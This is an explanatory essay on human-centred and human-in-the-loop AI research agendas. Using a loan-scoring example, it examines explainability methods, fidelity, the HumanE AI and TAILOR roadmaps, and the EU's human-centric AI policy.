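# Human-centred and human-in-the-loop AI as research agendas, and the place of explainability in them

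## What are these research agendas, and which ideas does a reader need first?

Human-centred AI is a research approach to designing and evaluating artificial intelligence by its effects on people's abilities, control and wellbeing. Human-in-the-loop AI is a narrower idea, in which a machine does part of the work and a person must contribute before the process produces a result. Researchers in both areas rely on explainability, the degree to which a given person can understand a system's workings or outputs for a given purpose. In 2019 the European consortium HumanE AI published a research plan that starts from explainable and accountable systems.

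A loan application shows how the three ideas fit together. A woman asks her bank for 20,000 euros and gives her income, debts, savings and time in her current job on a form. A model that the bank trained on earlier customers' repayment histories uses the form to calculate a score between 0 and 100. A clerk, who knows that the bank usually lends at 60 and above, sees her score of 52 and refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

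Real banks work in roughly this way. In 2025 the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's large banks, held workshops with 13 of them, and 10 used AI for credit scoring. In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the banks say their models support a human decision, although small retail loans sometimes go through automatically. The banks disagreed on what a human in the loop is. For some it meant only that an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked.

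The case raises three questions that people often confuse. The first, which is the concern of human-centred AI, is whom the system serves. A score that cuts the bank's losses may do nothing for applicants, or it may help reliable borrowers whom an older rule would have turned away. The second is what part a person plays. The clerk may weigh the score against other things he knows, or he may type in whatever the screen shows. The third is what the people involved can understand, and the clerk, the applicant and the bank's auditor have different needs.

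The answers can vary independently. A bank could publish a points table that anyone can follow and have a computer apply it with no human involvement. It could also let a clerk freely overrule a score he doesn't understand. Either arrangement could treat customers well or badly.

In *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI*, Koch and Fortes Rey (2020) make a similar distinction within explainability. They say explainable AI explains why the system decided as it did, while human-centred explainability explains how the result bears on what the user is trying to do. A list of the factors behind the 52 would give the first kind of explanation. The applicant probably wants the second, because she has to choose between reapplying, borrowing less and going to another bank.

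### Why a trained model can be opaque

An algorithm, not a person at the bank, derived the rule that produced the 52. Engineers chose a general form of model and fed it records of past applications and whether each customer repaid. The algorithm then adjusted the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions fitted the records. The resulting formula makes predictions but contains no reasons for them.

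Whether a person can read the formula depends on its form. In a linear model, each item on the application has one weight, so 1,000 euros more income adds the same number of points for everybody, and the clerk could check the sum by hand. In a model that combines several hundred decision trees, the effect of income may depend on debt in one tree and on age in the next. Deep neural networks are even harder to read. In *Managing explanations*, a paper on financial regulation, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to the number of parameters, which can exceed the number of data points, and to the volume of non-linear computation. They also cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. Showing the clerk every parameter would therefore not help him understand the model.

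*How the machine thinks*, an article on systems that classify and rank people, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy and complexity. All three can affect one loan application. The bank keeps its model confidential, the applicant could not read the code if she had it, and an expert with full access still cannot see why the model gives this application a score of 52. Disclosure would end the secrecy and plain language would help the applicant, but the expert's problem calls for technical research.

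Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the banks in the ECB workshops mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring, and that a few seemed to lack full transparency about how some models reached their results. It is hard to say how opaque banks' models are, because "based on decision trees" can mean a single tree that fits on a page or an ensemble of hundreds.

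### Kinds of explanation

The bank can give the applicant an answer in two broad ways. It can use a model that is transparent by design, or it can keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, name decision trees, rules and linear models as the forms that researchers generally accept as understandable. They also distinguish global interpretability, where a person can follow the model's whole logic, from local interpretability, where a person can understand only the reasons for one decision. The overview in *GFGE* (2026) confirms that both divisions remain standard.

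| Kind of explanation | What it provides | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent by design | A model simple enough to read directly | "We refuse anyone whose debts exceed half a year's income." |
| Post-hoc | A separate account of an opaque model | "This short rule matches our model's answer on most applications." |
| Global | The pattern across all cases | "Across all applicants, debt lowers scores more than anything else." |
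| Local | The reasons for one decision | "Your score was low mainly because of your car loan." |
| Feature relevance | A weight for each input | "Debt cost you 12 points and income 10; your time in the job added 4." |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would reverse the result | "With 5,000 euros more income you would have got the loan." |

The labels overlap. The feature-relevance example in the table is also local and, if the model is opaque, post-hoc.

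SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a common way to compute feature relevance. It starts from the average score over all customers, say 70, and divides the gap between that average and the applicant's 52 among her inputs, so that 70 − 12 − 10 + 4 = 52. In symbols, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₚ, where f(x) is the score for applicant x, φ₀ is the average score, and φ₁ to φₚ are the contributions of the p inputs. SHAP calculates the contribution of debt by comparing the model's expected output with and without knowledge of her debt, and averaging the difference over every order in which the inputs could become known.

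LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of her form, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The small model then serves as the explanation, but only for applications like hers.

A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change that would have made a rejected application succeed. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The paper warns that the smallest change is not always the most useful one to know, and suggests offering several. Our applicant, for example, may find it easier to pay off her car than to get a raise.

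A counterfactual can also be true and still mislead. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with 4,000 dollars in her account whose bank advises her to raise the balance to 14,000. She plans to save the difference over two years, assuming that a balance above 14,000 would also be fine and that turning 34 will not matter. The explanation supports neither assumption, because it covers only her current application with the balance changed to 14,000, and a complex model may reject applications that differ only slightly from that one. In a decision tree that the researchers trained on German credit data, the advice to raise savings to 100 Deutschmarks held only if the applicant did not open a checking account. The researchers want providers to state such limits alongside the explanation.

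### Fidelity

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. It is related to but distinct from accuracy, which is how well the model's predictions match the world (*Evaluating Explainability*, 2025). If the model wrongly predicts that a reliable borrower will default, an explanation that correctly reports the grounds for that prediction still has high fidelity. Guidotti and colleagues measure fidelity by checking how well an understandable model reproduces the opaque model's answers.

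However, two models can give the same answers for different reasons. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. Similarly, a bank could wrongly conclude that its refusals depend on postcode because a postcode rule matches them, when they are based on income.

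Rudin also argues more generally that any post-hoc explanation of a model too complex to read must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the model, and nobody would then need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and no applicant can tell whether she is that one. Rudin recommends using transparent models wherever the stakes are high, and denies that this usually reduces accuracy, citing a three-rule model that used only age and past crimes but predicted re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

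Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are less confident. They hold that advanced models often predict better, and that regulators may have to accept some loss of explainability, with safeguards. Rudin's position looks strongest for data like the loan form, where every column already has a plain meaning, and weaker for images, where Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define. Rudin also seems to move too quickly from calling an explanation imperfect to calling it untrustworthy. Any summary leaves something out, and a clerk can work with one if he knows roughly how much is missing and where.

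Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured this loss. They turned explanations back into predictors by adding up the effect of each input, then checked how well the result reproduced the original model on unseen data, across 13 real datasets and four families of model. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the model's average output. SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. LIME's score rose to 0.76 when each input's effect could be stretched or shrunk to fit, so part of its deficit was a matter of scale. The test covers only what a reader could recover by simple addition, and it leaves out a standard credit dataset because most of its columns take just two values. The exact figures may not carry over to loans, but a gap of this size is too large to ignore when explaining a single refusal.

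### Where the agendas came from

The worry about people supervising machines they cannot follow is older than machine learning and comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at process plants and aircraft, where automation had taken over the easy work and left operators to watch for rare failures. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens. Bainbridge added a condition that applies directly to the clerk. If an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria, and work at a speed, that the operator can follow, even where another way would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point of disagreement.

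Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, contributed the practice of designing from the user's point of view. Its early landmarks include the 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, cited in *Human-AI interaction* (2021), and the 1986 book *User-Centered System Design*, cited in *New research paradigms and agenda of human factors science* (2022).

Interactive machine learning then let users help train the model. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) credits Fails and Olsen with introducing the term to human-computer interaction in 2003. Fails and Olsen's program, Crayons, let people with no technical background teach an image classifier by brushing over the areas it had got wrong and seeing a new result immediately. Later experiments found that people tire of supplying labels, and that some people who taught a robot that kept asking questions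 lost track of what they were teaching.

After 2018, European research funding combined these strands into formal agendas. In a Horizon 2020 project, a consortium of universities, companies and other bodies carries out work funded by a grant from the EU's 2014–2020 research programme, usually awarded through a competitive call for proposals. A network of excellence uses such a grant to link research centres in many countries around a common programme, with staff exchanges and joint doctoral training.

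HumanE AI began as a preparatory project with 35 partners from 17 countries, according to *Europe's humane vision for artificial intelligence*, a page on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds. The grant was for coordination and support, so the main product was an agenda for later research. The partners wanted AI that extends human intelligence rather than replaces it, and they listed "fully explainable machine learning systems" among the challenges. TAILOR, a network of excellence on trustworthy AI, also wrote an agenda. Its draft *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* calls for work on both transparent models and post-hoc explanations.

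Both agendas assume that understanding an AI system helps people work with it, and the clerk's position shows why that is plausible. Suppose he knows that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, which the form does not ask about. To adjust for it sensibly, he needs to know what the score already includes. Rudin describes judges with the same problem, because COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime and many of them may not know it. Yet a list of the model's inputs, or a record of how often it has been wrong about people like her, might be enough for the clerk without an explanation of the model. This leaves open whether a system must be explainable before people can usefully take part in its work.

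## What does the European roadmap say about explainability and accountability?

*HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan* (Crowley, 2019) repeatedly touches on whether people need explanations before they can guide an AI system, without stating the question directly. Crowley drew on fourteen contributors from across Europe, whose fields range from machine learning to the ethics of technology. Two of them, Dino Pedreschi and Fosca Giannotti, also co-wrote the survey of black-box models by Guidotti and colleagues, so the group included specialists in explanation.

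The drafters met in Brussels in September 2019 to list research challenges and in The Hague in October to discuss methods. Crowley, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, then turned the material into a 32-page report in under four weeks, and calls the results preliminary. Individual word choices may therefore reflect haste or compromise. This matters for the plan's best-known pairing, of explainability with accountability, because it appears within a single pair of brackets.

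### The lost flagship

The consortium had hoped for much more than a report. CORDIS's *Toward AI Systems That Augment and Empower Humans by Understanding Us* describes HumanE AI as one of six projects that were to prepare competing proposals for two EU "Flagships", each a ten-year programme worth up to a billion euros. On 25 March 2019, about three weeks after the project began, the six coordinators learned that the Flagships would not be funded. Their new task was to build a research community, contribute ideas to the next EU research programme and find their own ways to continue their work.

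The change left HumanE AI with 18 reports and other products to deliver, and 71 person-months of funding to share among 50 groups. The original budget relied on senior researchers donating their time for a chance at a Flagship. According to CORDIS, the change made it much harder to ask them to do this.

The plan reflects both stages of this history. It lists research problems on the scale of a billion-euro programme but proposes a way of working that suits researchers with little money. In "micro-projects", a few researchers from different centres would meet in one place for a limited time and produce something tangible, such as a dataset or a paper. The consortium later won a grant for a successor, the network of excellence HumanE AI Net.

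### Five research areas

The drafters divide the work into five areas, and explanation has a different job in each.

| Research area | Aim | Role of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop learning, reasoning and planning | Systems whose work people can follow and change | Reasons at the end of a task, and feedback on progress before that |
| Multimodal perception and modelling | Systems that interpret people and places through sight, sound and other senses | Fitting an explanation to what the user is aware of |
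| Human-AI interaction and collaboration | Ways for people and AI systems to work as partners | Deciding when and how to reveal a system's inner processes |
| Societal AI | Models of large groups of people and AI systems | Making sense of collective effects |
| Ethics, law and responsible AI | Systems that respect rights and that people can challenge | Supporting high-stakes decisions |

The work on societal AI begins with an example that is awkward for anyone who puts explainability first, because every recommendation is understandable and the outcome is still bad. A car navigation system sends a driver around a traffic jam, and the driver can easily see why. When thousands of systems do the same, they jam the side roads and may make accidents more likely on the roads they recommend. Crowley concludes that such effects would raise new problems of explainability and accountability even if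 researchers had solved both for a single system.

### "Not just understand and follow"

In the plan's key sentence, which describes human-in-the-loop research, Crowley writes that people should be able to "not just understand and follow" how an AI system learns, reasons and plans, but also interact with that process, guide it and enrich it with human abilities, knowledge about the world and the user's own perspective. In brackets, Crowley explains the first part, understanding and following the process, as "being explainable and accountable".

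The words "not just" imply that understanding is a first step and is not enough, but they do not imply that guidance is impossible without it. Similarly, a music teacher who wants pupils not just to read notes but also to improvise is not claiming that improvising requires reading notes. Calling explainability a prerequisite for keeping people in the loop is therefore an interpretation of the plan, which does not use the word "prerequisite".

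Other passages give the interpretation some support. Crowley writes that to collaborate with people, systems must be able to explain their results, report progress and take in human input. The legal part of the plan lists transparency about automated decisions among the preconditions for ethical conduct, on the grounds that it enables safe and meaningful interaction.

But the drafters also propose several kinds of human guidance that don't require an explanation from the system. A system could learn by imitating a person, or from reactions in a user's voice, face and behaviour. Users of Crayons similarly corrected their image classifier without knowing how it worked. The section on collaboration also treats disclosure as selective. Crowley proposes to model the exchange between a person and an AI system as a game or a decision problem, and to work out when sharing information helps the partnership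 and when it doesn't.

The weaker reading therefore fits the text better. The roadmap calls for systems that people can both understand and steer, and understanding is expected to help with steering. Whether it is necessary probably depends on the kind of steering, and the technical programme gives some idea of which kinds require it.

### The technical programme

That programme, in section 3.1 of the plan, begins with how machines store knowledge. A neural network stores it as numbers that a bank clerk can't interpret. A symbolic system stores statements such as "a person who changes jobs has a new salary", which people can read and logic can combine. But someone usually has to write these statements, and symbolic systems handle messy data badly. The plan calls for hybrids that learn from data and also represent the world in a form closer to human thinking.

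One candidate, the logic tensor network, gives each logical statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network to make the statements as true as possible. Another converts a knowledge graph, a web of facts such as "nursing is a salaried occupation", into lists of numbers that a learning algorithm can use. Crowley concedes that researchers don't agree on how to combine the two traditions, and that their proposals range from fuzzy logic to linear algebra.

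The hybrids would allow a different sort of explanation. A feature-relevance method links an input to an output, as in "debt lowered your score by 12 points". The drafters find such links too thin. They want systems that reason with concepts the user shares, and that can retrace their reasoning as a colleague can. If the bank's system had a concept of future income, it could show the clerk that it had assumed the applicant's present salary would continue. The clerk could then correct that assumption if, for example, the applicant was starting a better-paid job next month.

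Crowley cites early work in this direction. One group used large knowledge graphs to produce explanations that nobody could have constructed from the data alone. Another worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In its approach, the system first learns a readable map of the possible situations and how one leads to another, instead of learning directly from raw inputs. It then learns which situations are worth reaching.

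#### Narratives

The roadmap presents narratives as a particularly promising approach. A narrative places events in order, links causes to consequences, and can cover things that nobody observed or that have not happened yet. People already use narratives to explain and predict, so they could connect human reasoning with a machine's internal representation. The roadmap calls for machines that learn from human narratives, explain themselves through narratives, and build narratives together with people.

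The idea goes back to the "scripts" of the 1970s, in which researchers described standard sequences of events, such as a visit to a restaurant, so that a program could fill in what a text left out. Crowley wants systems to generate scripts automatically, to avoid the limitations of the earlier work.

A narrative for the loan applicant might read: "You took out a car loan in spring, your savings fell over the summer, and customers with that pattern often miss payments in their first year." She would probably find this easier to follow than a list of points. But it also suggests that the car loan caused her savings to fall, which the model may not have computed at all. A faithful account of a complex model may have many loose ends that a good story would leave out. The narrative programme has no test for telling a good story from a faithful account, and this gap becomes more serious in the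 successor network's work.

#### Feedback with reasons

In ordinary training, a person supplies a label, such as "repaid" or "defaulted" for a loan. The roadmap calls for people to be able to say "this is wrong because..." and for machines to ask questions such as "Should we explore this?" A reason is more useful than a label because it can apply to many cases. If a clerk marks one loan refusal as wrong, the system learns about one applicant. If he adds that the form counts a debt the applicant has already paid off, the system could correct every application with the same fault. According to Crowley, human knowledge of categories, causes and common sense could make learning more efficient and its results more robust.

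This is the strongest technical argument for linking explanation with guidance. A system can use the clerk's reason for a correction only if it can connect his words to something in its own workings, and the clerk can correct it well only if he has some idea of what went wrong. The algorithms that attempt this come later. The plan names only one requirement for systems with humans in the loop, the hybrid representation. The machine uses shared concepts to explain itself to the person, and the person uses them to give feedback. On this account, explanation and feedback both depend on shared concepts, and neither is simply the foundation of the other.

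#### Composition and uncertainty

The roadmap also aims to make systems easier to understand by building them from parts. It gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that combined a component that judged board positions with others that learned from reward and chose which moves to examine. Engineers had found such combinations by trial and error, and the roadmap calls for a theory that makes the results reliable. If every part has a well-understood function, an engineer can trace a decision in one part to the output of another. The roadmap also proposes that systems learn to break themselves down into simpler components, so that people without deep expertise could build and maintain them.

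This would help the bank's auditor find out which component went wrong if, for example, one estimates an applicant's income and another her risk of default. But tracing an error to a component doesn't explain why the component produced that output. Knowing that the part of AlphaGo that evaluates positions rated a move highly does not explain the rating, and the same holds for a default estimate from a large neural network.

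The last part of the technical programme concerns uncertainty. A system that works with people should report how uncertain its outputs are, in terms they understand. Crowley mentions methods based on "conformity", which come with a guarantee. In a simple version, a bank uses a model to predict how much a customer can repay each month. The bank sets aside 99 past customers whose records were not used in training, and ranks the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 60 euros, the bank can add a margin of plus or minus 60 euros to its next prediction, and the resulting range will contain the true figure at least 90% of the time. In general, with n customers set aside and a tolerated failure rate of α, the bank uses the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

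The guarantee assumes that new customers resemble the 99, and it holds only on average, so the margin may be too narrow for some groups. The roadmap calls for carrying such measures of uncertainty through chains of components, so that uncertainty about the applicant's income would appear as uncertainty about her score. The system could then ask a person for clarification where it would help most.

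The bank could compute this kind of margin even for a model that nobody can interpret, and the clerk could still use it to see which cases deserve a closer look. So the roadmap itself includes a useful way to involve people that does not depend on explaining the model.

### Accountability, contestability and liability

The key sentence describes AI systems as "accountable". In the chapter on ethics and law, however, Crowley calls AI systems artefacts that bear no moral or legal responsibility, and adds that people can delegate control to them without delegating responsibility or liability. If the bank's model wrongly refuses the applicant, the bank must answer for it. The two passages are compatible only if "accountable" in the key sentence means something weaker, perhaps that the people who have to answer for a system can inspect it.

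The chapter uses "accountability" in more than one sense. In the passage on law, it applies to those who take risks with other people's rights, for example by processing their data or targeting them on the basis of inferences. Elsewhere it covers the whole governance of a system's design, development and use, including efforts to reduce bias. The legal sense is more demanding because it requires someone to answer for their actions, and courts can judge the answer and impose consequences. Good governance may improve a system but still leave an applicant with no one to complain to.

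Contestability is the applicant's side of the relation. Under the plan, people affected by AI decisions could challenge a system's research design and operations as well as its output. The applicant could dispute her score of 52 and also the bank's choice to train the model only on customers it had accepted in the past. Crowley extends the idea to impact assessments, in which a provider weighs its own interests against the rights of others, and argues that people who could suffer the consequences should be able to contest that weighing.

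To make such challenges possible, the roadmap proposes "legal protection by design", which means building transparency, accountability and contestability into a system's architecture. For example, the law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and the roadmap says engineers should translate that requirement into a technical specification. It distinguishes this approach from software that simply enforces a rule. Such software could apply an insurance contract exactly as written, cancelling a driver's cover as soon as a sensor reports speeding, without letting the driver argue that the sensor was faulty. The *HumanE AI Network* page by IRCAI, a research centre under UNESCO's auspices, lists a companion HumanE AI report that particularly emphasises legal protection by design.

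The plan's firmest demand concerns decisions in fields such as health, justice and job screening. Crowley writes that predictive tools which fail the explanation requirement "should simply not be adopted" in these fields. Crowley adds that tools on the market rarely met the requirement, so the rule, taken literally, would have excluded most products of the time. To support the rule, the plan cites provisions of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, that oblige organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. But a duty to inform people doesn't prohibit the use of a tool, so the rule looks more like the plan's own policy than a reading of the law.

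It is less clear what would meet the requirement. Crowley describes explanation as drawing a boundary between the details a decision-maker can safely ignore and the information they must have. This is a sensible standard because it depends on the decision at hand, not on how much of the model someone can display. But the drafters ask for explanations in meaningful terms without saying how faithful to the model they must be. A post-hoc summary might pass, and Rudin's objection would then apply, because nobody can safely ignore a detail if the explanation is wrong about which details mattered.

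The same passage calls for judging the quality of the final decision as well as the accuracy of the tool, which provides a way to test the demand for explanations. If clerks with explanations decide no better than clerks without them, the case for requiring explanations has to rest on something else, such as the applicant's right to challenge the result.

### Two dimensions in the TAILOR roadmap

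The TAILOR network treated separately the topics that HumanE AI had listed together in one pair of brackets. According to CORDIS, the network includes 54 partners from 20 European countries, along with around 100 other laboratories. A questionnaire brought in too few contributions, so the editors of its roadmap gathered material at workshops with researchers and industry. Törneholm (2022), in *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI*, presents the roadmap as a guide for research funders and decision-makers. In TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024), the network still calls it a first version and a living document.

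The draft roadmap has separate chapters on explainability, safety and robustness, fairness, accountability and reproducibility, privacy, and sustainability. TAILOR defines explainability as a system's ability to explain its results, justify its decisions, provide evidence for its choices and help people find out when, where and why it made a mistake. Accountability concerns governance and everyone with a stake in the system. The roadmap also describes an "accountability gap", meaning that harm from AI is difficult to attribute to any person or group.

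*Accountability and Reproducibility*, an entry in TAILOR's online handbook, defines accountability as the ability of particular people to give an account of what an AI system did. It recommends keeping logs and records that let investigators review a system before and after it goes into use. If the bank has stored the applicant's form, the version of the model and the name of the clerk, an auditor can run the model again, get 52 again and discover that a credit agency had supplied an old debt figure. The auditor then knows whose mistake it was, without having learned why the model gives this weight to debt.

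Conversely, the bank might explain the score very well while its managers blame the software company, the company blames the data and nobody corrects the decision. Explainability and accountability can each exist without the other, which is a good reason to list them separately.

The TAILOR roadmap does not completely separate explainability from accountability. It repeats, almost word for word, the HumanE AI passage about the boundary between what a decision-maker may ignore and what that person must know, including the claim that explanation is intertwined with accountability. Its references include several papers by Pedreschi and Giannotti, which may explain the overlap. The editors also see conflicts between the roadmap's dimensions, such as privacy and explainability. For example, a bank that justified a refusal by describing similar customers could reveal those customers' details.

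The TAILOR roadmap argues that an expert is more likely to rely on an AI system when she "or someone we can trust, somewhere" understands the reasons for its behaviour. This weakens the case for explaining everything to everyone. Patients, for example, rely on medicines without knowing the chemistry. If it is enough for an auditor or regulator to understand the system, the person in the loop may need only a sound basis for trusting them. But greater reliance is an improvement only when the system is right.

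A 2024 funding call reproduced by Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU research money, still lists improved "explainability and accountability" together in a single expected outcome. The European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* describes the networks' joint agenda from the same year, which sets out nine research challenges and adds safe and trustworthy foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) as a new priority.

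### Systems that people "feel they understand"

In its first 18 months, HumanE AI Net revised the 2019 agenda, made narratives the centre of its work on shared representations and widened its definition of explainability. The network's report on CORDIS describes trustworthy and explainable systems as those that people, individually and as a society, "feel they understand and are comfortable trusting", in contrast to systems that "only" meet hard technical specifications.

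A good argument for the change is that a technical specification can leave out who needs the explanation and what for. A method may reproduce a model's output very accurately and still leave the applicant with no idea what to do next. Someone who feels lost will probably not question or correct the system, so the feeling has practical effects. The word "only" also suggests that the network wanted to keep the technical tests and add the human side to them.

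People can feel that they understand a model when they don't. Suppose the bank tells the clerk that the model refused the applicant because of her unstable income. The reason is short and familiar, so he feels that he understands. If the model actually reacted to her postcode, he still doesn't understand the model. A faithful explanation with six interacting factors might leave him less satisfied but better informed. TAILOR allows for this by listing plausibility (whether an explanation convinces people) and faithfulness (another word for fidelity) as separate measures.

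A definition based on feelings also gives developers a poor target. The easiest way to make people feel that they understand may be to tell them a smoother story, and narratives, which the network favours, are well suited to that. Comfort is a poor target too, because a clerk who is comfortable with the system may approve its errors along with its good advice. That would be a failure under the 2019 standard, which concerned what a decision-maker has to know, even if the clerk reported no confusion.

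Some people will also say they do not understand a points table that they could apply correctly. Later experiments on users therefore need to measure more than satisfaction. One simple check is to ask the clerk how the score would change if the applicant paid off her car, and then run the model to see whether he is right.

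## What does calling AI human-centric commit anyone to?

The HumanE AI drafters met in Brussels five months after the EU published its first official guidelines for "human-centric" AI. In EU policy, the term means AI that serves people and respects their fundamental rights. Few people would oppose that, so it is hard to see what a bank or hospital commits to by using it.

### From a strategy to a law

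The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, adopted the idea in April 2018 in a strategy that put people at the centre of AI development. It appointed a High-Level Expert Group to write ethical guidance. The group published a draft in December 2018 and a final version on 8 April 2019. The draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the Commission's official page for the final version, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

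The fullest definition of "human-centric" in EU policy is in the glossary at the end of the guidelines. Krištofík (2026) quotes and criticises it in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Under this definition, a human-centric approach makes human values central to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI by respecting fundamental rights, which rest on the dignity and "unique and inalienable moral status" of human beings. The definition also covers the natural environment, other living beings and future generations. The EU's Joint Research Centre later compared the glossaries in European and international documents and chose this definition as the most useful for policymaking.

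The expert group's practical advice consists of seven requirements. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy statement of the same date, endorses them and explains what each involves.

| Requirement | What the Commission asks for | What it could mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Systems that support people's own choices and that people can oversee | The clerk can depart from the score |
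| Technical robustness and safety | Reliable results, honest reporting of accuracy and a fall-back plan | The same form always gets the same score |
| Privacy and data governance | Good data, and control for people over data about them | The bank does not guess at illnesses from card payments |
| Transparency | Records of decisions, explanations where possible, and notice that AI is involved | The applicant learns that a model scored her |
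| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for historic bias, and access for people with disabilities | The bank checks whether past refusals have skewed its data |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Attention to effects on society, nature and future generations | The bank looks at what its refusals do to a whole district |
| Accountability | Audits, impact assessments and redress | The applicant can have a wrongful refusal put right |

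The Commission includes explainability under two other requirements rather than making it a separate one. Under transparency, it asks for explanations "to the extent possible", and under oversight, it lists explainability as one of several control measures, alongside accuracy and adaptability. A bank could satisfy this wording with a model that nobody can fully explain. The wording is weaker than Krištofík's reading of EU policy as relying on explainable AI to reach its human-centric goals.

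The Commission is flexible about human control too. Other things being equal, it wants more testing and stricter governance for systems that people are less able to oversee, so it treats testing as a partial substitute for oversight. It also asks for less supervision of a system that could recommend an unsuitable book than of one that could misdiagnose cancer, because the stakes are lower.

The guidelines were voluntary, and the assessment list that came with them is a checklist for organisations to judge their own work. The group revised the list in July 2020.

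The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, brought the word into law. Under its opening article (European Commission, *Article 1*), the law's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. The recitals, introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons and help courts interpret it, add a little more. Recital 6 describes AI as a tool for people that should increase their wellbeing, and Recital 27 includes the seven requirements as non-binding principles. Recital 8, discussed in *Building on the EU's unique strategy for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Costa, 2024), links the human-centric approach to the protection of ethical principles.

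As Krištofík points out, Article 1 mentions human-centric AI in a single clause without defining it. The Act's binding duties, including those on transparency and oversight, are in other articles and apply whether or not anyone calls a system human-centric. A bank that uses the term in a brochure therefore takes on no extra duty under the Act. The aim still appears, in nearly the same words, in the first recital of a legislative text that the Council of the EU (2026) approved in June 2026.

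The Commission also hoped in 2019 that a "brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI" would give European companies a competitive advantage. In DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI*, Aguerre and Hasselbalch instead interpret the approach as putting human welfare above a system's economic success. The two aims are compatible as long as customers reward companies for protecting their welfare. Otherwise, a company has to choose between them, and Article 1 lists the market and fundamental rights side by side.

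National governments have been no more precise. *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations* examines Finland's AI strategy, which never defines human-centricity. The strategy sometimes uses the term to mean the wellbeing of citizens, companies and society, and sometimes to mean ways of managing data that give individuals more power.

### Four claims that can conflict

The EU documents combine at least four claims: AI should be a means to human wellbeing, it should respect people's rights, people should keep control of it, and its designers should start from its users' needs and abilities. Policymakers tend to list these together, as though a system that met one would meet the others.

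Imagine a hospital that starts using an AI system to choose drugs and doses for people with high blood pressure. Before that, a doctor would ask each patient whether she would accept dizziness in return for a lower risk of stroke. Now the system picks the treatment with the lowest predicted risk, the doctor approves it with a click, and the patient collects her prescription. Suppose strokes among the hospital's patients fall by a fifth.

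If wellbeing means health, the system has increased it. Whether the system respects patients' rights depends on what they consented to. A patient can still refuse the tablets, but if nobody tells her that a gentler drug exists, her consent means less than it used to. The doctor still has control, because the doctor can reject any recommendation, but the patient no longer shares in it. The system's users are the doctors, and the design might even be excellent for them.

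The Commission's statement does not settle the case, because the Commission asks for the user's overall wellbeing to be central and, in the same paragraph, for systems not to reduce human autonomy. It accepts that trade-offs between the requirements are "often unavoidable" and wants people to make them methodically and account for them. The hospital would therefore have to explain why it gave up some patient choice to prevent strokes, but another hospital could weigh the same trade-off honestly and reach the opposite decision.

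A better design could ease the conflict by showing the two best treatments with their side effects and leaving the choice to the patient and her doctor. But if many patients then chose the gentler drug, the number of strokes might rise again, and the hospital would again have to decide which claim matters more.

### What researchers mean by human-centred AI

Research on human-centred AI grew mainly out of design, not law. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is one of its most influential writers. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) describes his proposal as a move beyond the human in the loop to AI in the loop, where AI supports work that people direct.

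Shneiderman treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, whereas engineers have often assumed that more automation means less human control. A system can be high or low on each, and designers should usually aim for high on both. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, says this approach aims to produce reliable, safe and trustworthy systems that strengthen human performance instead of replacing people.

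| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low automation** | A clerk adds up points from a printed table and must follow the result | A clerk interviews the applicant and uses his own judgement |
| **High automation** | A model scores the form and a computer sends the refusal | A model scores the form, and the clerk can correct an entry, see the new score and make the decision |

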